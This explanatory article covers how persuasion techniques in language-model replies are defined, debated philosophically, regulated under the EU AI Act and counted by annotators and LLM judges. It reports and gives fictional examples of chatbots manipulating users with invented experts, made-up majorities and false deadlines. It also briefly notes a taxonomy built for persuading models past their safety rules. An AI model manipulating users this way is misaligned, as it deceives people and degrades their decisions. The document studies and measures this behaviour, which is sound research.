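# Persuasion techniques in language model output: how authority appeals, social proof and manufactured urgency are counted, and what they do to users

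## The three techniques and what it means to measure them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text that can change what a reader believes or does. Sometimes an operator has instructed the model to persuade, but often nobody has. A persuasion technique is a recognisable way of presenting a message that is intended to change beliefs or actions, or tends to change them. Authority appeals, social proof and manufactured urgency are three of the most familiar. Researchers count these techniques in model output and run experiments to test whether users change their minds.

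Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to move to a fixed-price electricity contract, and the model replies:

> Yes, I would switch. Energy economists recommend fixed contracts for households like yours *(authority appeal)*. Most of your neighbours have already moved to one *(social proof)*. Sign tonight, because offers like this will be gone by morning *(manufactured urgency)*.

In this fictional example, the model has no information about the neighbours or about when any offer ends. Its reply doesn't give a price, a contract length or a comparison with what the user pays now, and the reasons it gives could equally be used to sell something else, such as a gym membership.

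### Definitions and borderline cases

An authority appeal supports a claim with the standing of an expert, an institution or the speaker. *Persuasion Strategies in Advertisements* (2022) lists expertise, third-party approval and credentials among the signs of authority. The codebook of *Lumen* (2021), a machine-learning tool for finding influence cues in text, uses a broader definition. It covers literal authorities such as judges, reputable bodies such as a bank, and an "indirect" kind, in which a company or person, often fictitious, creates a setting of authority. One of its examples is the phrase "Autopsy says". By that standard, almost any attribution counts, including those a careful writer adds so readers can check a claim.

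Speakers can also claim authority for themselves. *Relational Appliances* (2026) describes a talking robot in a refrigerator that recommended food to volunteers, and when it recommended overnight oats it spoke as "your certified nutrition robot". That claim to be certified is an authority appeal. The robot's designers also wrote its recommendations in a confident tone, without hedging, which makes it sound like an expert but is not an authority appeal, because it claims no authority for anyone. Chatbots often sound like experts too. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, took length, bullet points and formal language as signs that their simulated chatbot replies were realistic. A count of authority appeals leaves out tone and style, so it may understate how much a model gains from sounding knowledgeable.

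Social proof supports a claim or a choice by citing what many people, or similar people, think or do. The refrigerator robot used it to recommend fruit, saying, "The other volunteers I've worked with all chose fruit." In the examples that Poungpeth and colleagues gave their annotating model, mentioning a large number of people is enough to count as social proof, as in "Millions of people have been where you are", from a conversation about giving up smoking.

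That sentence states how many people share an experience, without hinting that anyone will think less of a reader who keeps smoking. If the electricity reply had added that the neighbours were starting to wonder about the user, it would have moved from stating a majority to pressing the user to conform. Social psychologists call it informational influence when people treat others' choices as evidence about the world, and normative influence when people try to meet others' expectations. *Persuasion Strategies in Advertisements* uses the term social proof only for the informational kind, with customer reviews as the typical case, and puts the normative kind under social identity. The informational kind can be useful. For example, a shopper would want to know if most people who bought a kettle sent it back.

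Manufactured urgency is pressure to act soon, based on a deadline, scarcity or danger that the speaker has invented or exaggerated. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) gives "limited time", "exclusive access" and "only a few left" as typical wording. *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework for analysing persuasive text, and the *Lumen* codebook both treat scarcity and urgency as one category.

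Readers can't tell from wording alone whether a deadline is real. Tax returns do have due dates, and a chatbot that stresses one is helping the user. When the refrigerator robot warned, "We're going to run out of yogurt soon!", only someone who had checked the shelf could tell whether it was true. People who label transcripts usually don't have that kind of information, so a count of urgent wording will tend to include some honest warnings.

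### Where the categories come from

Most of the vocabulary for persuasion techniques comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational research on persuasion, lists his six principles of influence: reciprocity, consistency, social proof, liking, authority and scarcity. Cialdini later added a seventh, unity, which is the influence of belonging to the same group as the speaker. The survey traces the principles to older theories and experiments, including Solomon Asch's work on conformity (1951), Stanley Milgram's on obedience (1963) and Jack Brehm's theory of reactance (1966), which is about how people respond to threats to their freedom to choose.

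Urgency falls under scarcity, one of the six, which Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, describe as an offer that is "scarce and time limited". Explanations of why it works differ somewhat. *Persuasion Index* attributes the effect to reactance, in which a deadline threatens a person's freedom to choose later, so the person pursues the restricted option harder. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* attributes it to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind What You Ask For*, say that shrinking opportunities cause discomfort, which leads to quick decisions.

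A second source is research on "dark patterns", interface designs that push users towards choices they might not otherwise make. In 2018, Colin Gray and colleagues sorted examples that designers had collected into five strategies: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. In 2019, Arunesh Mathur and colleagues searched about 11,000 shopping websites and arrived at seven categories, including urgency, scarcity and social proof. Typical examples of these three are the countdown timer, the low-stock message and the notice that another shopper has just bought the same item. Neither scheme has a category for authority. Researchers can reload a shop's page to see whether the countdown starts again, but they can't do this with a chat transcript.

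The Elaboration Likelihood Model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, is the usual explanation of why such signals can work despite how little information they may carry. It describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, a person is motivated and able to weigh the arguments, and persuasion depends on how good they are. On the peripheral route, the person does not weigh them closely and relies on signals that are easier to read, such as who is speaking and how many others agree. A user on the central route would ask the electricity chatbot which economists it meant and what the contract costs, while a user on the peripheral route would accept "economists recommend" instead of making the comparison.

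The shortcut of trusting experts is often sensible, because nobody can check everything and experts are right about their own subjects more often than strangers are. It fails when the signal is present without the thing it normally indicates, as when a model cites economists who don't exist.

Poungpeth and colleagues apply the two routes to chatbots. In their data, the models relied mainly on logic and evidence, which the researchers assign to the central route, while people answering the same questions on Reddit leaned more on emotion, testimony and social norms. This mapping is rough because the route depends on how a reader processes a sentence. A reader who takes a statistic as a sign of expertise without examining it is on the peripheral route, even if the sentence is labeled "evidence".

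### The main lists compared

Cialdini proposed six principles to explain why people comply, and researchers have turned them into labels. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, for example, had four researchers mark which principles appeared in each of several hundred model responses.

Yi Zeng and colleagues published a much finer list in 2024, with 40 techniques divided into ethical and unethical ones. Bozdag and colleagues count 13 families of techniques in it, and Poungpeth and colleagues count 15. The list separates endorsement by an expert from endorsement by an authoritative body, supply scarcity from time pressure, and social proof from injunctive norms, its term for appeals to what other people expect or approve of.

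Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, extended the list to 42 strategies and classed 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned. The 11 include "authority impersonation", threats, rumours and false information, but not time pressure or supply scarcity. An invented deadline would presumably get two labels in this scheme, false information for the lie and time pressure for the urgency.

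Google DeepMind's list serves a narrower purpose. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) count eight cues that they regard as manipulative, although philosophers dispute the boundaries of that term. The cues are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, othering and maligning (blaming or disparaging an out-group), inducing doubt in one's surroundings, inducing doubt in one's own perception, false promises, social conformity pressure, and false urgency or scarcity. The team chose them from a longer catalogue after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, who judged these eight the most important for tracking threats to a person's ability to deliberate.

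| Technique | Cialdini's principles | The 40 techniques of Zeng and colleagues | Google DeepMind's eight cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority appeal | Authority | Expert endorsement; authority endorsement | None |
| Social proof | Social proof | Social proof; injunctive norm | Social conformity pressure (the pressing kind only) |
| Manufactured urgency | Scarcity | Time pressure; supply scarcity | False urgency or scarcity |

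Because that cell is empty, a model could attribute every claim to a doctor who does not exist and still score zero on DeepMind's count, provided it avoided the eight cues. A plausible reason for the gap is that a judge looking for cues in the text has trouble telling a genuine expert opinion from a fabricated one. Akbulut and colleagues contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and trustworthy evidence, and only the genuine opinion is evidence of that kind.

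The same difficulty affects urgency, for which DeepMind does include a cue. The cue has the word "false" in its name, but its definition covers pressing someone "by emphasising a limited timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity", whether or not the deadline is real.

The choice of list can change the result. The electricity reply gets three labels under Cialdini's principles and three under the 40 techniques (expert endorsement, social proof, time pressure). Under DeepMind's cues it gets one, or two if the annotator reads the sentence about the neighbours as pressure. Percentages from studies that used different lists are therefore not comparable, even where the categories have similar names. Bozdag and colleagues conclude that the field has no unified set of categories. Muir and colleagues have since proposed another set, with seven strategies and 42 techniques, arguing that earlier lists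 mostly suited a single setting, such as negotiation or charity appeals.

### Propensity and efficacy

Researchers can measure how often a model uses a technique and whether people change their beliefs or behavior after the exchange. Akbulut and colleagues call the first propensity and the second efficacy.

Propensity is the share of responses that contain the cue at least once under stated conditions (a given model, topic and set of instructions). A response with five urgent sentences counts once. Wei and colleagues compute their rates over whole conversations instead, which can give a very different result. If each of ten conversations has five model responses, and exactly one of the five contains an urgent sentence, the rate is 20% by response and 100% by conversation.

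Measuring efficacy requires human participants and a control group. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, participants rated their position on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked to the model or read a set of static cards, and then rated it again. They could also act on their position, for instance by signing a petition. The experiments compare the two groups using an odds ratio. If 60 of 100 people who chatted changed sides and 40 of 100 card readers did, the odds are 60 to 40 in the first group and 40 to 60 in the second, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that the odds were the same in both groups. The cards also favoured one side, so the ratio measures the chat's effect relative to one-sided reading, not to no material at all. Wei and colleagues also measure belief change, but their model tries to convince a juror played by another language model, so their results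 are weak evidence of how people would respond.

An efficacy figure of this sort measures the effect of the whole conversation. When a reply contains both a sound argument and a made-up deadline, the argument may be what persuaded the user, which is why Akbulut and colleagues speak of persuasive rather than manipulative efficacy. To credit a single technique with the effect, a study has to vary that technique or at least relate its presence to the outcome.

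Research on how models persuade people differs from research on how to persuade models, for example to ignore their safety rules. Zeng and colleagues, however, drew up their 40 techniques for persuading models.

Of the two, propensity is much easier to measure, because a developer can count cues before the public uses the model. Akbulut and colleagues point out that cue counts could warn developers of a model's manipulative impact before release if they reliably predicted changes of belief. In their own experiments, however, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often people changed their beliefs or actions. Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one technique in nearly every model response they examined, but they also caution that the presence of a technique does not make a message persuasive.

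## When persuasion becomes manipulation

A chatbot can cite an authority, a majority and a deadline in one reply without manipulating anyone. If a user asks how to file a tax return, it might mention that the return is due at midnight, that most people now file online and that the tax office advises keeping a copy. If all of that is true, the reply helps the user. Philosophers disagree about what would make a reply like this manipulative.

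Robert Noggle surveys the philosophical debate about manipulation in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). He separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when manipulation is wrong. Few philosophers simply define manipulation as wrongful influence, because some manipulation seems justified, such as when an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb. A common view is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning there is always a moral reason against it, but stronger reasons can outweigh it.

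Most writers contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can evaluate, and with coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. They disagree about what distinguishes manipulation from the other two.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The paper argues that people usually know when someone is reasoning with them or threatening them, so they can take that influence into account and include it when they explain their own decision. They can't do this with an influence they don't notice, and couldn't easily notice if they tried, so they act for reasons they can't recognise. People who find out afterwards feel played, which for Susser and colleagues sets manipulation apart from persuasion and coercion.

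The full definition adds that the manipulator acts intentionally and exploits a weakness in the target's decision-making, such as a cognitive bias. One example is a form of social proof, in which the manipulator triggers the target's tendency to conform by indicating what others have decided. Deception also counts, since planting a false belief is one way to steer people without their knowledge.

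The main objection is that some manipulation is open. Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), takes an example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels, even though she may see exactly what he is doing.

Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are usually failed attempts at concealment. Once people know that someone is trying to influence them, they can take that into account when they decide. They argue that a person who often attempts hidden influence is manipulative, but strictly speaking has manipulated someone only if the target stayed unaware of it.

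Klenk objects that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices it. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride by asking what her colleagues will think when they see her in the car. On this view, he has manipulated her only if she misses the trick, although he does the same thing either way. The view also suggests that victims should have been more alert, which makes it tempting to educate the public and leave the manipulators alone.

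An obvious fix is to define manipulation as attempted hidden influence. Susser and colleagues come close to this when they call attempted covertness central. This definition accounts for the salesman but not for Janice's father, who hides nothing, unless we say that he merely pressured her. Covertness therefore looks like a common feature of manipulation but probably not a necessary one.

If influence has to be hidden to count as manipulation, a chatbot operator could avoid manipulating users by announcing that the assistant earns a commission and uses sales techniques. Klenk describes a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows precisely how the targeting works, so a disclosure would tell her nothing new. She tries to ignore the targeting, but she begins to doubt whether she should stay childless.

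### Faulty mental states

An older idea, that manipulation bypasses reason, is either too narrow or too broad. Taken literally, it would cover little besides subliminal messages, if they worked as people imagine. It would leave out most guilt trips, because someone who gives in to one has usually thought about it. If bypassing reason means any influence other than rational argument, the idea also covers graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Noggle mentions both examples, and neither seems manipulative.

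His own proposal, from 1996, avoids both problems. He holds that a belief should be true, attention should go to what is relevant to the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. He defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards. Manufactured urgency fits this definition well. A false "only today" gives the reader a false belief about the deadline, draws her attention from the price to the time left, and makes her more anxious than she has reason to be. Fear of a real danger suits the situation, so under this definition an appeal is not manipulative merely for being emotional.

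Pressure is harder to classify as manipulation if manipulation means causing false beliefs or inappropriate emotions. Suppose a user's friends really would think less of her for leaving a shared subscription, and a chatbot keeps reminding her of this until she renews. She has no false belief, and her discomfort may suit the situation, but many people would say the chatbot manipulated her. Nagging and emotional blackmail raise the same difficulty.

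Noggle responded in 2025 with what he calls the Mistake Account. He argues that pressure works when people act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, and that doing so is a mistake just as holding a false belief is. This explains why a user might renew a subscription while thinking that she shouldn't. The account is less convincing if she reasonably decides that it's worth a few pounds a month to be left alone.

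Philosophers also disagree about whose standards determine whether the induced state is faulty. In Noggle's 1996 version, manipulators try to induce a state that they themselves regard as faulty. Werner discusses this approach in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024). Others, such as Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, under which the state must actually be faulty. The difference matters for language models because they sometimes produce false statistics with no sign that anything in the system marks them as false. A user's belief in an invented figure about what most people do would be faulty by the objective standard, but it might not be faulty by the model's own standard, if it has one.

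### Indifference to reasons

Klenk draws a different lesson from the counterexamples. Manipulators can work openly or secretly, through emotion or argument, and with true or false claims. He borrows a case from Moti Gorin in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the most effective way to win, and would have used slogans if those had worked better.

Since the methods have nothing in common, Klenk looks for something that manipulators lack. On his definition, someone manipulates a person when two conditions hold:

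1. They aim to get the person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. They disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons to the person being influenced. The manipulator may still have excellent reasons for acting. A parent who tricks a child into taking medicine cares about the child's health, but picks the trick because it works.

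Klenk accepts that his definition covers many ordinary sales, since sellers often don't care whether a pitch helps the buyer understand anything. He responds that manipulation is not bad by definition and is often permissible with young children. This is consistent, but it means that calling a model's reply manipulative in his sense is not yet a criticism, and we need a separate theory to identify the objectionable cases. Noggle points out that a neutral definition leaves out part of what people usually mean by "manipulation".

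The account is still useful for language models, because it is doubtful that they have intentions. Noggle describes an algorithm that tries different content and layouts and keeps whatever increases purchases. It may settle on something that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen it. One response is to drop intent from the definition of manipulation. Another is to keep intent and conclude that the algorithm does not manipulate, or does so only in a looser sense. A third is to blame the designers for taking too little care.

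Klenk's 2022 wording does not fully avoid the problem, since "aims" and "disregards" sound like descriptions of a mind. His later version, in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024), refers to functions instead. (It also replaces "careless" with "indifferent", because "careless" wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy.) A website that makes a subscription hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers in, whatever its designers intended. YouTube's "watch next" system selects videos for a specific goal, and whether a video gives viewers a reason to watch it does not help explain why it was selected.

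For a chatbot, the corresponding question is why its training and instructions produced this sentence rather than another. Researchers can investigate that without settling whether the model has a mind, and Klenk suggests starting with counterfactual comparison. For example, an evaluator could remove the deadline from the model's input and check whether the reply still includes advice to hurry. If it does, the real deadline did not explain the urgency.

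A single comparison would not prove much, and Klenk regards both testing and how to avoid classing all generative AI systems as manipulative as unsolved problems. In 2022 he doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, because most of them could not comprehend causality. He cites a 2018 book for this, which predates today's chatbots, and the functional version doesn't depend on that claim. If developers train a model to give accurate explanations, revealing reasons could be one of its functions, however it does so internally.

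A broad definition of manipulation may also be easier to accept for machines than for people. Christian Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Developers need a definition they can apply to a model's outputs. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) proposed one, and Google DeepMind later used its framework in experiments. The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, but acknowledges that many real conversations contain both. For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session.

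Rationally persuasive output and manipulative output are both likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. Rationally persuasive output provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or misrepresents information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade people's decision-making.

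The definition would fail without that last condition. Trusting a doctor's advice on medicine is a mental shortcut, and a reply that quotes a doctor takes advantage of it, but the reply is manipulative only if it also tends to make the user make a worse decision.

El-Sayed and colleagues quote the definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence, but their own definition of manipulative output requires neither intent nor concealment. Of the philosophical accounts of manipulation, the one based on faulty mental states is probably closest to theirs.

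The framework also distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage manipulation does to people's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking, whatever they go on to do. Outcome harm comes from the resulting belief or action. Either can occur alone. Good advice may persuade someone to cook a child a nutritious meal, which would cause outcome harm without process harm if the child had an allergy to one of the ingredients that the person didn't know about. A false deadline may get a man to book a medical check-up he needed anyway, which would be process harm with a good outcome. In this scheme, rational persuasion carries no process harm provided the audience can follow it, but overwhelming a user with technical terms she doesn't understand is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion.

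El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm, partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Encouragement to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They also think the process has fewer confounding causes, which makes it easier to tackle, and that companies have neglected it in favour of policies on outcomes such as self-harm. They expect that manipulation leads people to make worse choices, and that reducing it would therefore also prevent some outcome harm.

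They rank deception and "manipulative strategies" as the mechanisms with the highest risk of process harm. They class false authority as deception, and social conformity pressure and fearmongering (exaggerating or inventing dangers) as manipulative strategies. They do not list urgency separately.

Scholars disagree about whether manipulation always harms autonomy. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation doesn't take away people's ability to choose, and typically relies on their choosing for themselves. Klenk and Jeff Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), argue that a victim of manipulation can still be fully autonomous, and that anyone who claims a loss of autonomy should test for it empirically. Noggle suggests that defenders of the autonomy view could reply that false beliefs make people less able to achieve their chosen ends, which is a loss of autonomy in some sense.

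This answer works best when the deception succeeds. If a user reads "only today", laughs and closes the window, it is hard to say how she was harmed. The reply still fits the definition of manipulative output because it was likely to mislead, so a count of such replies includes failed attempts as well as successful ones.

### The same sentence with different facts behind it

The accounts are easier to compare using specific cases. In the fictional examples below, each sentence comes from a chatbot's reply to a user, and its wording stays the same while the facts change.

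| Sentence in the reply | Facts that make it good advice | Facts that make it suspect |
|---|---|---|
| "Professor Keller recommends this diet for your blood pressure." | Keller is a cardiologist and has studied the diet | Keller is a famous astronomer who happens to follow the diet |
| "Nine in ten of your colleagues have joined the pension scheme." | The employer's records show this, and the colleagues compared the alternatives | The model made the figure up |
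| "You need to do this today." | The user's tax return is due at midnight | The user is looking at a discount that will still be there next week |

The invented figure and the false deadline are the simplest cases. Both give the user a false belief, which counts as evidence of manipulation on the hidden-influence account and on Noggle's, and both misrepresent information in El-Sayed and colleagues' sense. On Klenk's account they are not necessarily manipulative, because the model may have repeated an error from a source that was supposed to inform the user. The case for calling them manipulative is stronger if the system would have produced the same line without any source.

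The astronomer example is harder to classify because the sentence about her is true. On Noggle's account, the fault lies in trusting Keller more about blood pressure than her work justifies. It is unclear whether the example counts as hidden influence. Susser and colleagues require that the target couldn't easily become aware of the influence, and this user could look Keller up in a minute. Whether that counts as easy presumably depends on whether the user would think to check.

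Accounts of manipulation also disagree about the good versions. Suppose an operator has tuned a sales assistant purely to sell accounting software, and it mentions the real tax deadline because deadlines raise sales. The user learns something true and useful. On the faulty-mental-state account this is not manipulation, and El-Sayed and colleagues would call the sentence rational persuasion. On Klenk's account it is manipulative, for the same reason that the politician's sound arguments are. His verdict is less perverse than it may seem, because he is defining what makes an action manipulative and leaves open what it takes for the person on the receiving end to count as manipulated.

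Social proof is harder to classify when the majority is real but isn't evidence that its choice is better. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a customer that most subscribers are on the annual plan, but they are on it because the website selects it by default. The subscribers never compared the options, so their number isn't evidence about which plan is better. El-Sayed and colleagues count statements about what most other people do as social conformity pressure, whether or not the statements are true. Their definition of rational persuasion gives a better reason for concern, since it requires *relevant* facts and this one isn't relevant. What most people chose can be relevant in other cases. Someone choosing a messaging app has good reason to care which one most of her friends use, even if they all picked it by accident.

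Emotional warnings can be hard to judge for the opposite reason, because they may look manipulative when they are warranted. A user says he has crushing chest pain and will sleep it off, and the model replies, "You could die tonight. Call an ambulance now." The reply is urgent and frightening, and it may tell him nothing new. It would count as manipulation under a definition that included every non-rational influence. On Noggle's account it isn't manipulation, because the fear suits the danger. It isn't fearmongering either, as long as the danger is neither invented nor exaggerated. The same words would exaggerate the danger of a mild cold, and for many symptoms in between, only someone with medical knowledge could say how much alarm is appropriate.

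An annotator who has only the transcript often can't tell whether a claim is true, and may not be able to judge its relevance either, since that depends on what the user is trying to decide. The aim behind a sentence is even harder to judge, because the same wording can serve several aims. The evidence for the aim is in the operator's instructions, the model's training, and how the model's replies change when the facts change. Noggle's account depends mainly on truth and relevance, Klenk's on aim, and the hidden-influence view on what the user could have noticed.

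### The EU AI Act

European Union law uses some of the same ideas but adds a requirement of harm. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, prohibits companies from selling, supplying or using an AI system when three conditions are met together:

- The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
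- The resulting decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft in which harm only had to be "likely", but the adopted wording is "reasonably likely", as repeated in a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

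Legal commentators often describe the ban as covering hidden influence. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* refers to covert influence, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* refers to people whom AI manipulates without their noticing. The article's wording is broader, because subliminal techniques are only one of the alternatives it lists.

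Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, a system can use manipulative techniques "purposefully" even if no person intends the manipulation. According to DLA Piper, it is enough that the system deploys the techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the prohibition in the same way. The law therefore avoids the question of whether a model has intentions, as Klenk's functional version does, although the legal test concerns the distortion of behaviour and Klenk's concerns how the method came to be chosen.

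The guidelines contrast manipulation with "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions as well as reason. In DLA Piper's summary, lawful persuasion includes explaining the system's objectives and how it works. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) adds respect for individual autonomy, and the law firm Wiggin also lists the user's consent, compliance with other laws and whether the design is meant to undermine autonomy. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the guidelines as saying that personalised advertising is "not inherently manipulative", so long as it avoids the prohibited techniques and does not exploit vulnerabilities, but dark patterns can count as manipulative or deceptive techniques. Transparency is central to the guidelines' distinction, as it is for Susser and colleagues, but it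 would be little help to Klenk's marketing expert, who already understood the advertisements.

The third condition, significant harm, is the largest difference from the philosophical accounts. DLA Piper reports that applications not reasonably likely to cause such harm are in principle outside the prohibition. A shopping assistant that falsely says a ten-euro discount ends tonight would produce manipulative output by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, but it would probably fall outside Article 5(1)(a), even if consumer law forbids the claim. A similar false deadline could fall within the article if it pushed people to move their retirement savings into a worthless investment. A regulator who knew only how often a chatbot invents deadlines would have evidence about its techniques, but would still have to show that the replies had the objective or effect of distorting decisions, and that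 significant harm followed or was reasonably likely.

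## How techniques are identified and counted

To say how often a model uses a persuasion technique, researchers turn a definition into labels on text, and then turn the labels into a rate. Most studies follow roughly the same steps:

1. They write a codebook, which defines each technique and gives examples.
2. They choose the unit of text that receives a label, such as a sentence, a response or a whole conversation.
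3. People label a sample.
4. The researchers check how far those people agree with one another.
5. They give the codebook to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to label text, and compare its labels with the human ones.
6. The judge labels the full set, and the researchers compute the rates.

The judge is there because audits have outgrown human readers. Poungpeth and colleagues, for example, needed labels for 7,657 model responses.

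Researchers were labelling persuasion by codebook before there were chatbots. In 2020, SemEval, a series of competitions in computational linguistics, ran a task in which teams built software to mark propaganda in news articles and assign each passage one of 14 techniques. Appeal to authority had its own category, but "bandwagon", which is close to social proof, was so rare in the articles that the organisers merged it with another rare technique, comparing an opponent's view to Hitler's. A 2023 edition had 23 techniques, including appeals to authority, popularity and time.

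Researchers have since applied such detectors to text written by language models. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) trained one detector for each of six propaganda techniques. Human annotators who labelled 200 articles agreed closely on whether each article was propaganda, but agreed less on individual techniques. The researchers dropped one technique, "doubt", because agreement on it was low.

### Two pipelines in detail

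Google DeepMind's pipeline, which Akbulut and colleagues describe, uses a codebook of eight manipulative cues. Some of the definitions require the annotator to judge facts outside the response. An appeal to fear must exaggerate or invent a danger, and a false promise must be one that the speaker has no means of keeping and that is very unlikely to come true. An annotator can mark social conformity pressure from the response alone, if it contains pressure to follow a group's norms.

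The unit of analysis is a single model response. To test their judge, the team assembled 499 responses from 271 conversations, some of them synthetic and some from early versions of their experiments. They collected 5,401 annotations from crowd workers, outside experts and their own staff. Checking each response for eight cues meant 3,992 yes-or-no questions, with an average of about 1.35 annotations each.

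The judge's score depended heavily on which examples the team used. One set contained clear positive and negative examples of each cue, labelled by two to five professors who study manipulation and influence. On this set, the judge's accuracy was 0.948, its precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 0.928, and its recall (the share of real cues it found) was 0.938.

The other set was meant to be difficult. For each cue, it held up to 100 responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it had many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. Measured against two human labellers, the judge's accuracy fell to 0.573 on this set and its precision to 0.699. Experts also labelled a few of these responses. Their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and their agreement with the lay labellers was −0.046.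 Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable, if conservative, concept of the cues than laypeople have. But 0.15 is also close to chance, so a more cautious reading is that the judge, the experts and the lay labellers hardly agreed with one another on borderline cases.

Neither score measures how accurate the judge was in the experiments, because that depends on how many responses were borderline. The team did limit the full run to conversations about public policy, the subject on which they had validated the judge.

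Poungpeth and colleagues, at Northwestern University and the University of Washington, used Zeng and colleagues' list of 40 techniques in their audit. Two expert annotators labelled 53 model responses separately and then discussed their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.597 when averaged over techniques and 0.847 when all decisions were pooled. The audit reports both values as the outcome of the discussion, so they may be higher than the annotators' agreement before it.

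The team then compared 18 candidate judges, one for every combination of three models, two prompts and three randomness settings. In early trials, GPT-5 mini marked more techniques than the annotators had, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked fewer. The team therefore told the judge to name up to three prominent techniques per response, and counted a technique as present if either annotator had marked it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best under these rules. Its "accuracy@3" was 98.1%, which probably means that at least one of its labels was right in 52 of the 53 responses. Its precision was 58.3%, so even with the lenient rule, about four in ten of its labels seem to have matched neither annotator.

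The team used the same 53 responses to pick the best of the 18 candidates and to report its score, which tends to make the winner look better than it is. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), a study of spoken conversations with GPT-4o, avoided this by refining its judge's prompt on 38 hand-coded transcripts and testing it on another 19. On those 19, the judge agreed with the first human coder 92.1% of the time and with a second coder 90.1%.

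The limit of three labels per reply may also lower the measured rates of some techniques, particularly urgency. Suppose a long reply explains a pension scheme step by step, quotes statistics, presents the cost as an investment and ends with "but do decide tonight". It contains four techniques, so the judge has to leave one out, and may well omit urgency because it appears only in the short final sentence.

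### Kappa and rare techniques

Two annotators who mark almost nothing will agree on almost everything. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators read 1,000 responses, looking for manufactured urgency. Each marks 20, and they share 10.

| | Second annotator: urgent | Second annotator: not urgent |
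|---|---|---|
| First annotator: urgent | 10 | 10 |
| First annotator: not urgent | 10 | 970 |

If two annotators each mark 20 of 1,000 responses as urgent, and 10 of those are the same, they agree on 980 responses, or 98%. If they each marked 20 at random, they would on average agree on "not urgent" 96.04% of the time (0.98 × 0.98) and on "urgent" 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02), so chance agreement is 96.08%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. If the technique were more common, and each annotator marked 500 responses with 490 the same, they would still agree on 98%, but kappa would be 0.96.

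The lower figure is a reasonable warning in this example, though people sometimes treat it as an unfair penalty for rarity. When one annotator saw urgency, the other agreed only half the time. Some studies also report an adjusted kappa that sets chance agreement at 50% however rare the technique is. In this example it would be 0.96, which hides the annotators' disagreement about urgency.

Small samples make agreement scores less reliable. For one of their codes, Frantzi and colleagues report 94.7% agreement, an adjusted kappa of 0.90 and an ordinary kappa of 0.64. They used 19 test transcripts, so 94.7% agreement means one disagreement. One more or one fewer would have changed kappa a great deal. Another of their techniques was too rare to evaluate.

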